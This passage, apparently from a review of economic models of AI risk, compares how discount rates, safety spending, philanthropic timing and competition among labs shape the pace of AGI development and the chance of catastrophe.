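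A planner's willingness to take a risk is therefore weak evidence of how soon that planner will want to launch. Jones's high log-utility cutoffs are a reason for haste only if we also assume that delay won't make AI safer.

### Adopting AI one sector at a time

A society can also start with its least dangerous uses of AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology will cause a disaster. If it does, every sector that uses it suffers damage in proportion to its capability, and some of those sectors can't switch back. The planner maximises

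∫ e^(-rt) × (output − damages) dt

Another unit of output is always worth the same, so η is zero. The planner adopts the technology in a sector if the extra output now exceeds the expected loss from a disaster that leaves the sector stuck.

Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming. Suppose people initially put that chance at 20 percent, and that a disaster, if one is coming, has a 5 percent chance of striking each year. After 20 years without a disaster, their estimate falls to 8 percent. Adoption is therefore gradual, beginning with the sectors where a disaster would do the least harm.

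Suppose the old technology improves at 2 percent a year, while the new one starts out 50 percent more productive and improves at 3 percent a year. Suppose also that half of the sectors that use the new technology get stuck in a disaster, with yearly damages spread evenly between one and five times their output. The table shows how much of the economy should use the new technology.

| Discount rate | At the start | After 20 years without a disaster |
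|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | 8 percent | 47 percent |
| 5 percent | 22 percent | 99 percent |
| 6 percent | 38 percent | All |
| 10 percent | All | All |

Impatience strongly favours adoption, because a sector that adopts gains output immediately, while the damage comes later and can be permanent. The direction of this effect follows from Acemoglu and Lensman's adoption rule whenever adoption is optimal for any sector.

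Faster growth in the new technology lowers the best initial level of adoption. If the technology improves at 3.5 percent instead of 3 percent, a planner who discounts at 5 percent starts by adopting it in 17 percent of sectors instead of 22 percent. Damages grow with capability, so faster progress increases the permanent loss, while a short delay gives up little of the total future benefit. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, the best level of adoption falls to zero.

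The result depends on damages growing in proportion to capability. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) shows that if damages are fixed, faster growth speeds up adoption. They think proportional damages better describe many of AI's feared dangers, since a more capable system can do more harm. This seems reasonable for deliberate misuse, but less so for a disaster that would already kill everyone, because a more capable AI couldn't raise the death toll.

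The model also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed however widely they use the technology. If some dangers appear only in use, limiting use to learn about them first would slow that learning.

In the model, private firms adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. Sector-specific taxes can correct this. If governments can't set such taxes, a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors can still help.

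### How much extinction risk a planner would tolerate

*The Economics of p(doom)* compares annual growth of 1.75 percent without an AI takeover with annual growth of 5 to 40 percent after one. It also varies the date of extinction, which makes it the most direct test of how timing affects the role of the discount rate. These are its results for growth of 30 percent.

| What the planner accepts | η | r = 0.2% | r = 1% | r = 3% | r = 5% |
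|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest chance of immediate extinction | 1 | 88% | 69% | 45% | 34% |
| Highest chance of immediate extinction | 1.5 | 0.08% | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| Earliest date of certain extinction | 1 | 267 years | 85 years | 42 years | 30 years |
| Earliest date of certain extinction | 1.5 | 3,567 years | 613 years | 196 years | 118 years |
| Highest chance of extinction after 50 years | 1 | 89% | 84% | Any | Any |
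| Highest chance of extinction after 50 years | 1.5 | 0.08% | 0.35% | 1.2% | 3.3% |

(The last two rows also include a 0.003 percent chance of immediate extinction.)

If AI brings a boom that is certain to end in extinction, the gains come first, so a more impatient planner accepts an earlier extinction. If extinction may instead come immediately, a more impatient planner with log utility tolerates less risk, as in Jones's model.

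Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction. Their figures support this only for log utility (η = 1). With η at 1.5, which they consider realistic, the risk people would accept mostly rises with the discount rate, because people's utility is already close to its upper bound and they have much more to lose than to gain in the distant future.

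Discounting has both effects when utility is logarithmic and there is a chance of extinction after 50 years. Raising the discount rate from 0.2 to 1 percent slightly lowers the highest chance of extinction worth accepting, because much of the gain comes after year 50. At 3 percent, the first 50 years count for enough to justify adoption even if extinction is certain to follow.

Growiec and Prettner also let the yearly hazard rise with consumption towards an upper limit. With η at 1.5 and growth of 30 percent, the highest limit the planner accepts is 0.00016 percent a year at a discount rate of 0.2 percent and 0.015 percent a year at a discount rate of 5 percent. The danger builds up after the gains have begun, so a higher discount rate again favours adoption.

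The tiny risk tolerances at η = 1.5 depend on how good life is assumed to be today. The published figures correspond to current consumption of about 47,000 times the subsistence level at which utility is zero. Today's wellbeing is then within half a percent of its maximum, so the planner would reject even a half-percent risk of immediate extinction, whatever the growth rate. This assumption also makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's calibration.

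Using Jones's value of 6 for life today, with the other assumptions unchanged, raises the tolerated risk at a 3 percent discount rate from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. Varying the discount rate from 0.2 to 5 percent moves the tolerated risk only between 4 and 16 percent. In this comparison, the value of life today affects the tolerated risk far more than the discount rate does, and the claim that a planner would reject almost any extinction risk needs better evidence about that value.

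Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption a planner would give up to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. With log utility and growth of 30 percent, the planner would give up 98 percent of consumption every year at a discount rate of 1 percent, and 81 percent at a rate of 5 percent. The share is lower at the higher rate because the planner gives up consumption every year, while the growth this protects comes late.

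### When the total becomes infinite

Very fast growth can make a model's total wellbeing infinite, and its recommendations then stop being useful. If consumption grows at rate g and η is below 1, wellbeing eventually grows at (1 − η)g. The discounted total is finite only if

r > (1 − η)g

With η at 0.7 and growth of 30 percent, the discount rate has to exceed 9 percent. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model η is zero, so the discount rate has to exceed the full growth rate. A planner who discounts at 3 percent therefore can't use the model to study growth of 30 percent.

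*The Economics of p(doom)* sets η to 0.7 in some cases. In these cases, if the discount rate is 3 percent and AI raises growth to 10 percent or more, total discounted utility is infinite with AI and finite without it, so the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. If the discount rate is 0.2 percent, even ordinary growth makes the total infinite, so the model can't rank a world with AI against one without it.

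These infinities come from assuming that growth never slows. Suppose instead that AI raises growth from 2 to 30 percent for a limited time, with η at 0.7, a discount rate of 3 percent, and a year of life worth 6 years of consumption today. If the boom lasts 20 years, consumption rises about 400-fold and the planner tolerates an extinction risk of up to 66 percent. If it lasts 50 years, consumption rises about 3 million-fold and the tolerated risk is 94 percent. The tolerated risk now depends on how long the boom can last, so a modeller has to justify the assumed length as carefully as the discount rate.

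With log utility, wellbeing grows by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage, so any positive discount rate gives a finite total. The total is also finite when η is above 1, because wellbeing then has a ceiling. But the tolerated extinction risk can still differ greatly between the two cases. In Jones's model of permanent adoption, with AI growth of 10 percent and no change in mortality, the tolerated risk rises towards 80 percent with log utility and falls towards zero with η at 2 as the discount rate approaches zero.

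The ceiling is an assumption about the post-AGI world, but economists estimate η from choices people make among goods that exist now. If AI led to new goods of the kind Chow and colleagues discuss, the gains from growth would arrive later and be larger than a fixed ceiling allows, and a patient planner would have more reason to accept an early risk.

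## Dividing resources between safety and capability

In the search for the best launch date, safety improved just because time passed. But safety work also takes money that could be spent on bringing AGI closer. Suppose one actor with no rival has to divide a budget between the two. Capability spending makes the prize arrive sooner, and safety spending makes it more likely that AGI delivers the prize. How much the actor should spend on capability depends on the value of getting the prize sooner, which depends on the discount rate.

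### What a faster arrival is worth

If AGI arrives at a constant rate λ, the expected discount factor is λ/(λ + r). Raising λ by 1 percent raises the discounted prize by r/(λ + r) percent, because the numerator grows by 1 percent and the denominator by λ/(λ + r) percent.

| Discount rate | Average wait of 2 years | Average wait of 10 years | Average wait of 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.002 percent | 0.01 percent | 0.03 percent |
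| 1 percent | 0.02 percent | 0.09 percent | 0.23 percent |
| 3 percent | 0.06 percent | 0.23 percent | 0.47 percent |
| 10 percent | 0.17 percent | 0.50 percent | 0.75 percent |

Capability spending is most valuable when the discount rate is high and AGI is far off. If AGI is only two years away, shortening the wait by 1 percent brings it about a week sooner, which is worth little. A patient actor also gains little from reaching AGI sooner.

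By contrast, raising the chance of a safe outcome by 1 percent, say from 80 to 80.8 percent, always raises the value of the prize by 1 percent. With a 3 percent discount rate, this gain is more than four times the gain from a 1 percent faster arrival rate if the wait is ten years, and almost 18 times if the wait is two years.

Any chance of losing the prize to an outside cause also adds to the discount rate r here. If the average wait for AGI is ten years, a person with no impatience but a 2.5 percent yearly chance of dying gains 0.2 percent in expected value from a 1 percent increase in the arrival rate.

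### A worked example

Suppose the actor spends a share x of the budget on capability and the rest on safety. AGI arrives at a rate of 0.2x a year, and the chance of a safe outcome is √(1−x). If everything goes to capability, AGI arrives after five years on average and always ends in disaster. If everything goes to safety, it never arrives. The value today, as a share of the prize, is

0.2x/(0.2x + r) × √(1−x)

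A 1 percent increase in capability spending raises this by r/(0.2x + r) percent. A 1 percent increase in safety spending raises it by half a percent, because of the square root. At the best split, another dollar is worth the same on either side, so the ratio of capability spending to safety spending equals the ratio of these two percentages:

x/(1−x) = 2r/(0.2x + r)

Multiplying out gives 0.2x² + 3rx − 2r = 0, and the positive solution is

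x = (√(9r² + 1.6r) − 3r)/0.4

| Discount rate | Best capability share | Average wait | Chance of a safe outcome | Value today, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 9 percent | 54 years | 95 percent | 0.90 |
| 1 percent | 25 percent | 20 years | 87 percent | 0.72 |
| 3 percent | 37 percent | 14 years | 80 percent | 0.56 |
| 10 percent | 50 percent | 10 years | 71 percent | 0.35 |

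The size of the prize does not affect the split between safety and capability. Small errors in the discount rate lose little value. An actor who should discount at 1 percent but chooses the split that suits a 3 percent rate loses only 3 percent of the value, while one who should discount at 0.1 percent but chooses the split that suits 10 percent loses more than a fifth.

This is an illustration, and neither the 0.2 nor the square root comes from data. At a 3 percent discount rate, the best capability share would fall from 37 to 15 percent if capability spending worked ten times as fast, and rise to 59 percent if it worked ten times as slowly. Only the ratio of the discount rate to the speed of progress affects the split, so doubling the speed has the same effect as halving the discount rate.

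The assumed return on safety spending matters just as much. If a 1 percent increase in safety spending raised the chance of a safe outcome by 0.1 percent instead of 0.5 percent, the best capability share at a 3 percent discount rate would be 65 percent. As *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out, nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard, so modellers have to assume a value for this return.

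Labs' safety shares differ widely. Gan reports that OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by 2023 to aligning superintelligence, while safety took about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026. Impatience alone can't explain a 6 percent share in the worked example, because even an infinitely impatient actor would spend a third of the budget on safety. An actor who chose 6 percent would also have to believe that 1 percent more safety spending raises the chance of a safe outcome by no more than 0.06 percent. Competition could also explain a low share.

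### Spillovers and income before AGI

Some safety work also makes AI more capable. If a dollar of such work speeds up the arrival of AGI by a quarter as much as a dollar of capability work, the actor should spend less on capability work, as the second column of the table below shows.

The third column adds income before AGI. A company earns a steady profit until AGI arrives, a safe AGI doubles that profit forever, and an unsafe AGI ends it. The last two columns use the payoff and life expectancies from Bostrom's model of lifespans. Each figure is the best percentage of resources to devote to capability.

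| Discount rate | Prize only | Safety work speeds arrival | Profit before AGI | Lifespans, equal quality | Lifespans, doubled quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 9 | 0 | 6 | 34 | 34 |
| 1 percent | 25 | 0 | 17 | 31 | 35 |
| 3 percent | 37 | 16 | 24 | 26 | 36 |
| 10 percent | 50 | 33 | 32 | 16 | 38 |

With the spillover and a 3 percent discount rate, AGI still arrives after 14 years on average, but the chance of a safe outcome rises from 80 to 92 percent because the actor puts everything the spillover saves into more safety work. At a discount rate of 1 percent or less, the actor stops funding capability, because safety work alone brings AGI within 20 years on average. An actor with no rival therefore has no reason to do less safety work because of the spillover.

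A company that already earns a profit could lose it, so at every discount rate it spends less on capability than a company with no existing profit. The effect shrinks as AGI becomes more valuable. If a safe AGI multiplied profit by ten instead of two, the best capability share at a 3 percent discount rate would be 35 percent, close to the 37 percent for a company with no existing profit.

In the lifespan columns, even a very patient person wants a third of the budget spent on capability, because people die while waiting for AGI. If life after AGI is longer but no better, a higher discount rate lowers the best capability share, just as it delayed the launch in Bostrom's model. If AGI also doubles the quality of life, the discount rate makes little difference, and the best share stays between 34 and 38 percent.

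### A lab that also serves customers

The budget in the worked example has only two uses, but a real lab also sells computing power to customers, as does the lab in Gan's single-lab model. At full speed, that lab gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. The model's regulator tries to minimize the chance of catastrophe while limiting both the delay and the loss of services to customers.

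Both kinds of research have diminishing returns. Halving the share for capability research delays the final stage of AI development by only about four months, from month 18 to month 22. Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth, partly because half of that learning needs no dedicated compute. A lab can do some of that learning by studying the models it has already deployed.

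A unit of safety compute taken from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard than a unit taken from customers, because slower capability research leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up. But taking compute from capability research also delays the date when that research ends and frees its compute for customers. In the baseline, customers are the better source if they can use more than 63.5 percent of all compute after that date. If they can use less, the lab should take compute from capability research too.

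Gan finds that the lab should concentrate its use of compute for safety early, relative to the compute it gives customers. Early knowledge reduces all the danger that follows, and early customer services are worth less because compute and model quality are still growing. If the loss of customer services is limited to 11.5 percent, taking compute only from customers and using it early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. If the probability at full speed is instead 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. The 75 percent figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan doesn't treat it as an estimate.

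The discount rate has little effect on this timing. Growth in compute raises the value of customer services by about 5.8 percent a month, and a discount rate of 3 percent a year reduces that growth by only 0.25 percentage points.

### How much a whole economy should spend

A government could pay for safety out of national income, so that the money comes from consumption instead of from capability research. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, calculates the best amount. In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for a period of T years, at the end of which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. If they spend a share x of GDP on safety each year, the probability of extinction is

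p0 × (1 − φ + φ·e^(-αx))

Here p0 is the risk with no spending, φ is the part of it that money can remove, and α measures how well the spending works. AI development goes ahead no matter how much people spend.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending | 1 percent | 0 to 2 percent |
| Part of the risk that money can remove | 50 percent | 0 to 100 percent |
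| Share of that part removed by one year's GDP | 50 percent | 0 to 99 percent |
| Value of a person's remaining life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger is over | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Yearly discount factor | 0.99 | Fixed |
| Weight on future generations | None | None |

Under the baseline assumptions, spending a full year's GDP would lower the risk only from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Even so, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

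The recommended spending is so large because people value their own lives highly. US agencies value an average American's life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent and gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP.

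At the best level of spending, another dollar on safety is worth as much as another dollar of consumption. Jones writes this condition as

s/(1−s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

where s is the share of income spent on safety. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and the value of life is in years of consumption. With what Jones considers low values for all three, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP.

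This calculation leaves out future generations. Jones finds that even a modest concern for one future generation the size of today's population raises the best share from 15.8 to 29.5 percent.

The discount rate, r, has a limited effect here because people benefit from safety spending within ten years. The $10 million value of a life already reflects how people discount the rest of their lives, so r applies only to the years until the danger is over. Changing only r in Jones's formula gives optimal safety spending of 16.8 percent of GDP when r is 0.1 percent, 13.7 percent when r is 3 percent, and 6.0 percent when r is 10 percent. Optimal spending falls to zero only when r is above about 15 percent.

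Uncertainty about the size of the risk and how well safety spending works matters more. Halving the initial risk lowers the best share to 8.3 percent, and doubling it raises the share to 23.2 percent. People who fear extinction more therefore spend more on preventing it, which fits the exception Growiec and Prettner make for spending that lowers the risk itself. The best share is lower when safety spending works badly, because it buys little, and when it works very well, because less is needed. The share is 7.2 percent if spending one year's GDP on safety removes 20 percent of the removable risk, and 12.5 percent if it removes 80 percent.

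Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, usually because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. With the other inputs at their baseline values, an initial risk of 0.1 percent would be low enough that spending would not be worthwhile.

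Lashkari doubts that the comparison with Covid-19 holds, because the pandemic's deaths were obvious and it is less clear what spending on AI safety would buy. He puts US spending on climate change at about 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP and investment in AI at about 1 percent. Jones's baseline would therefore have the country spend about 16 times as much on AI safety as it was investing in AI. In slides from August 2025, Jones says a much smaller sum, a third of 1 percent of GDP (about $100 billion), is easy to justify.

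Lashkari also points out that most proposals for reducing AI risk would affect the pace of AI development, which Jones takes as given. If safety spending slowed AI, people would also have to count the benefits they lost by waiting. If slowing AI reduced the risk with less sacrifice than any other method, Jones's model could not show it, because people in the model can buy safety only with money.

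### Spending now or later

A philanthropist with a fixed fund also has to decide when to spend it. Money spent today can help even if AGI arrives soon, while invested money grows and pays for more safety work if AGI arrives late.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, model a single funder who controls all the money that philanthropists have set aside for AI risk. The funder chooses how much to spend each year on safety research and on influence over AI developers. Both have diminishing returns and can lose value over time, and influence becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it. The funder maximises

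∫ f(t) × S(t) × e^(-rt) dt

where f(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t and S(t) is the chance that it goes well if it does. The discount rate, which they set at 2 percent a year, stands mainly for other catastrophes that would make the work useless.

They estimated that funders were spending at most 3 percent of their capital a year. In their model, the best rate for 2022 to 2030 was much higher.

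| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival in 2030 | Median arrival in 2040 | Median arrival in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25 percent | 18 percent | 15 percent |
| Medium | 30 percent | 12 percent | 10 percent |
| Hard | 35 percent | 6 to 8 percent | 5 to 9 percent |

(Cook and Corlouer give more than one figure for the last two hard cases.)

A harder problem is a reason to spend faster if AGI is close, because the funder has little time to catch up, but a reason to spend more slowly if AGI is decades away, because the funder does better to let the money grow until it can make a real difference.

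A higher discount rate makes Cook and Corlouer's funder spend more on safety now, whereas in Jones's model it reduces safety spending because households can consume whatever they don't spend on safety. Cook and Corlouer's funder gets no value from money left over after AGI, so impatience affects only when it spends.

Suppose a fund can spend its money on safety now or invest it for 20 years and spend four times as much then. AGI is equally likely to arrive in year 5 or year 25, and the chance that it goes well rises with the square root of total safety spending before it arrives. The fund should spend 39 percent of its money now at a discount rate of 0.5 percent, 57 percent at 2 percent, and 95 percent at 5 percent. But if AGI has a 75 percent chance of arriving in year 5, the fund should spend everything now at any discount rate, even zero.

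One commenter on Cook and Corlouer's post argued that pure time preference should be zero and that a rate of 2 percent was far too high for extinction risks other than AI. If the 2 percent rate reflected only those risks, humanity would have an 86 percent chance of going extinct from them within a century. Cook and Corlouer cite forecasts that put the chance of a global catastrophe this century at 18 percent, or about 0.25 percent a year. In the example above, using 0.25 percent instead of 2 percent would lower the share to spend now from 57 to 36 percent.

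Cook and Corlouer can partly defend the higher figure because their rate covers extinction, smaller disasters, and the chance that other people solve the problem first. Any of these would make the fund's own work unnecessary or useless. But because the rate combines extinction with a good outcome, other people's success, readers can't infer humanity's chance of survival from the 2 percent. Separate terms for extinction and other people's success would make the assumptions about each visible.

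Another reviewer thought errors in the model made its numbers unreliable. One error made the value of last-minute spending, after a clear warning that AGI was near, depend on whether the model counted money in dollars or millions of dollars. Cook accepted the criticism but replied that the main results assumed no last-minute spending.

Michael Dickens, who had earlier argued for investing now and giving later, reached lower figures with a simpler model. Once a decade, philanthropists choose how much of their capital to spend on safety research, without knowing when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed to make it safe. If they fund too little, everyone dies. Otherwise, they benefit from the money they have left, and each doubling of that money adds the same benefit.

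This model has no separate discount rate. The reason to spend early is that AGI might arrive before the invested money can help. With a median arrival date of 2050, which Dickens took from surveys, the philanthropists should spend about 3 percent of their capital a year as that date approaches. If the median is ten years away, they should spend 5 percent a year in the first decade. If it is 100 years away, they should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1 percent a year.

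Much of the gap between the two models comes from the value of leftover money. In an earlier version of Dickens's model, where the only goal was to prevent extinction, spending took up a much larger share of the capital each decade, and sometimes all of it.

The AGI arrival dates assumed in both models are now outdated, and the 2026 forecasts that could replace them differ. In July 2026, the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both medians use a demanding definition of AGI and assume that it arrives before 2100.

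The time remaining until AGI matters more than the calendar year. The Metaculus date is about six years away, while Cook and Corlouer's earliest case put AGI eight years away when they wrote. If nothing else had changed, the recommended rate in their model under the Metaculus forecast would be at least the 25 to 35 percent a year in the first column. The experts' date is 24 years away, between the second and third columns, which implies 5 to 18 percent a year.

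Their assumptions about money are out of date too. They started from $4 billion growing 20 percent a year and named the FTX Foundation as one of the main funders. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the foundation, went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published. In their model, a smaller fund or slower growth lowers the share to spend each year, which partly offsets the effect of an earlier AGI.

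## Adding competitors

An actor with rivals has a reason to hurry even if it isn't impatient, because a rival could win the prize first. Economists first modelled this problem for patents. As Fudenberg and Koh recount, Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) and the first models that followed it related an industry's structure to the speed of its research, with firms making a single investment choice. Later models let firms watch one another's progress, so a firm that had fallen behind could leapfrog the leader or become discouraged.

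### Rivals and the discount rate in a patent race

Suppose a firm reaches an invention at a constant rate h a year, its rivals together reach it at rate k, and only the first to arrive gets the prize B. A rival's success is one more hazard of losing the prize, so k adds to the discount rate r, and the firm's expected prize is worth today

h/(h + k + r) × B

For a single actor, a 1 percent faster arrival rate raises the value of the prize by r/(h + r) percent. With rivals, the gain is (k + r)/(h + k + r) percent. The table shows this gain for firms that each have an average wait of ten years.

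| Discount rate | No rival | One equal rival | Two equal rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.01 percent | 0.50 percent | 0.67 percent |
| 1 percent | 0.09 percent | 0.52 percent | 0.68 percent |
| 3 percent | 0.23 percent | 0.57 percent | 0.70 percent |
| 10 percent | 0.50 percent | 0.67 percent | 0.75 percent |

Without rivals, a firm that discounts at 10 percent gains about fifty times as much from speed as one that discounts at 0.1 percent. With two rivals, it gains only about an eighth more. Even a very patient firm then wants to hurry, because arriving late usually means getting no prize.

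A firm that loses a patent race gets no prize and can't recover what it spent. A race to AGI could also end in a disaster that destroys every competitor's payoff, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that the classic patent models don't include this shared risk.

### The hurdle for one more month of delay

Gan's model of competing labs includes both the contest between them and the danger they share. It covers a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a constant share of its compute for capability research. A lower share delays each new level of capability, so safety knowledge has more time to accumulate before it arrives. Gan calls the fall in cumulative hazard per month of delay the "value of a month". The hurdle is the smallest such value at which an actor accepts the delay.

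Under a common rule, all labs slow down together, so a month's delay leaves each lab's chance of winning unchanged and reduces its discounted payoff by a fraction r. Each lab should therefore accept the delay if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least r.

A lab that slows down alone removes only one Nth of that hazard, because each of the N labs is a separate source of danger. It still loses r to discounting, and it also becomes less likely to win the prize. Two quantities determine how much that costs:

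- κ measures how much timing matters in the contest. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against any one rival by e^κ.
- π is the prize's share of everything at stake in the industry, or prize/(prize + N × business), where each surviving lab owns one business.

When N labs are level, each has a chance of 1/N. One lab's delay of a month lowers its own chance by about κ × (1/N) × (N−1)/N. Multiplying this by the prize and dividing by the lab's total stake, prize/N + business, gives a proportional loss of κ(N−1)π/N. If V is the value of a month, the lab accepts the delay when

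V/N ≥ r + κ(N−1)π/N

and multiplying by N gives the racing hurdle:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π

Gan's calibration uses three labs, an r of 0.25 percent a month and a π of 0.5. With κ at 0.075, a one-year lead over two rivals who are level with each other raises a lab's chance of the prize from 33 to 55 percent. A month's delay lowers a lab's chance by about 1.7 percentage points, a loss of 2.5 percent of its stake. Discounting raises the loss to 2.75 percent. Because delaying alone removes only a third of the hazard that a joint delay would, the lab requires a value three times as large, or about 8.3 percent.

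The common rule requires only 0.25 percent. The racing hurdle is 8.3 percent, of which 7.5 points come from the contest, 0.25 from discounting, and the remaining 0.5 from each lab ignoring two thirds of the hazard its speed adds.

In the calibration, the value of a month falls as the labs slow down, so a lower hurdle leads to a slower and safer takeoff. The table also includes two cases in which Gan removes one of the causes of racing.

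| Case | Hurdle, percent a month | Compute for capability research | Takeoff | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |
| Race in which speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.75 | 0.33 percent | 55 months | 12 percent |
| Race in which each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75 | 3.1 percent | 37 months | 33 percent |
| Full race | 8.3 | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |

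If every lab in the full race delayed by one more month, the chance of survival would rise from 25 to about 27 percent. Every lab would be better off, but none has a reason to delay longer on its own.

### Making the labs more patient

To test whether impatience causes the race, we can hold the strength of the contest fixed in the formula for the hurdles and change only the discount rate.

| Yearly discount rate | Common hurdle, percent a month | Racing hurdle, percent a month | Takeoff in the race | Catastrophe probability in the race |
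|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7.5 | About 20 months | About 70 percent |
| 3 percent | 0.25 | 8.3 | 18 months | 75 percent |
| 10 percent | 0.83 | 10.0 | 14.6 months | 81 percent |

(The outcomes at 0 and 10 percent come from interpolating between the cases that Gan reports. At 10 percent, the labs put all the compute they can, 95 percent, into capability research.)

Competition alone is enough to sustain most of the race. Labs with no impatience would still race, and would take only about two months longer than labs that discount at 3 percent a year.

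When the labs follow a common rule, discounting is their only reason to reject a delay that would lower the hazard. Raising the discount rate from 3 to 10 percent a year would shorten the takeoff from 69 months to about 53 and roughly double the probability of catastrophe, to 13 percent. At a rate of zero, the labs would accept every month of delay that still lowered the hazard. The discount rate therefore matters more once competitors have agreed to slow down.

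But a deadline can make the discount rate unimportant again. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country's frontier AI stopped advancing. Gan finds that if a common rule may delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best takeoff lasts 30 months and carries a 47 percent chance of catastrophe. Another month of delay would still be worth more than 4 percent at that point, so the labs would use the whole year at any discount rate up to about 50 percent a year.

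The number of labs affects the race more than the discount rate does. With κ, the prize and each business unchanged, the racing hurdle is 5.0 percent for two labs, 8.3 percent for three and 10.6 percent for four. Adding a third lab raises the hurdle by more than increasing the discount rate from zero to 10 percent does. It also shortens the takeoff from 28 months to 18.

Gan assumes here that total hazard stays the same when more labs work at the same pace. If each extra lab instead adds its own hazard, the part of the hurdle that comes from the contest is highest with three labs, and each lab may slow down as others enter. Total risk still rises with each added lab in the cases he calculates, which go up to five labs.

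Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also study the number of competitors, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. According to Gan, they find that splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts those resources toward speed. Fudenberg and Koh describe their model as a static game, in which firms decide only once. Like the one-step races described earlier, a static game has no sequence of dates over which patience could change firms' choices.

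### How much depends on the assumed speed

The contest matters so much partly because of how Gan chose κ. Nobody has measured how much a month's lead is worth to an AI lab. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, calculated that a month is worth 8.3 percent at that speed, and set κ so that the racing hurdle would equal that figure.

The discount rate is also an assumption. If labs discount at 10 percent a year, refitting κ to the same racing speed would leave the hurdle at 8.3 percent but lower the contest's part of it from 7.5 to 5.8 points. Without any contest, labs would have to discount at 33 percent a year to race at that speed. The 12.2 percent that large American companies reported in 1995 would account for only about 3 of the hurdle's 8.3 points. Impatience alone is therefore an implausible explanation for the speed, if the assumed danger and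 speed are right.

The formula contains only the product of the contest's sensitivity and the size of the prize, so data on the racing speed couldn't show how much each contributes to the hurdle. If κ stays at 0.075 but the prize's share falls from 50 to 25 percent, the racing hurdle falls to 4.5 percent and the catastrophe probability to 49 percent.

The share of the extra risk that the contest explains also depends on the order in which Gan removes the causes. Moving from a full race to a common rule lowers the catastrophe probability by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest provides 91 percent of that reduction if he does it first, but only 39 percent if he first makes each lab count all the hazard it adds. The causes reinforce each other because a lab that counts a third of the hazard needs three times as much hazard reduction to make up for any private loss, including a loss of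 position in the contest.

The assumed level of danger matters even more. The calibration starts from a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, which Gan treats as the upper end of a range. If that chance is 25 percent instead, a month is worth 1.7 percent at the racing speed, and the contest accounts for 69 percent of the extra risk if it is removed first and 20 percent if it is removed second.

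If the probability at full speed is below about 12 percent, labs would develop at the assumed speed even without a contest. At 10 percent, for example, a month is worth only 0.63 percent when labs devote half their compute to research. Discounting and uncounted shared risk alone lead three labs to require 0.75 percent, which is more than a month is worth, so they would develop even faster than Gan assumed.

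In these less dangerous cases, patience matters again. Without a contest, if the full-speed probability is 10 percent, labs would exceed the assumed speed if they discounted at more than about 2.5 percent a year. If the probability is 5 percent, that threshold falls to about 1.2 percent. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent for comparable outcomes. Gan argues that his model should use a higher figure because it assumes a full-speed takeoff.

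### Restraint by one lab

A lab can't get the full benefits of a common rule by following it alone. If one of Gan's three labs slows to the rule's 0.06 percent research share, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The catastrophe probability falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction if all three labs were bound by the rule. The lab that slowed would also gain by speeding up again, so a voluntary promise to go slowly wouldn't last.

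The labs respond similarly to extra safety work. Raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute lowers the catastrophe probability in the race to 54 percent. The probability would fall further if the labs kept their old pace, but each month of delay is now worth less to them, so they raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent. With the safety share at 25 percent, a speed rule for all labs would lower the probability to 4 percent.

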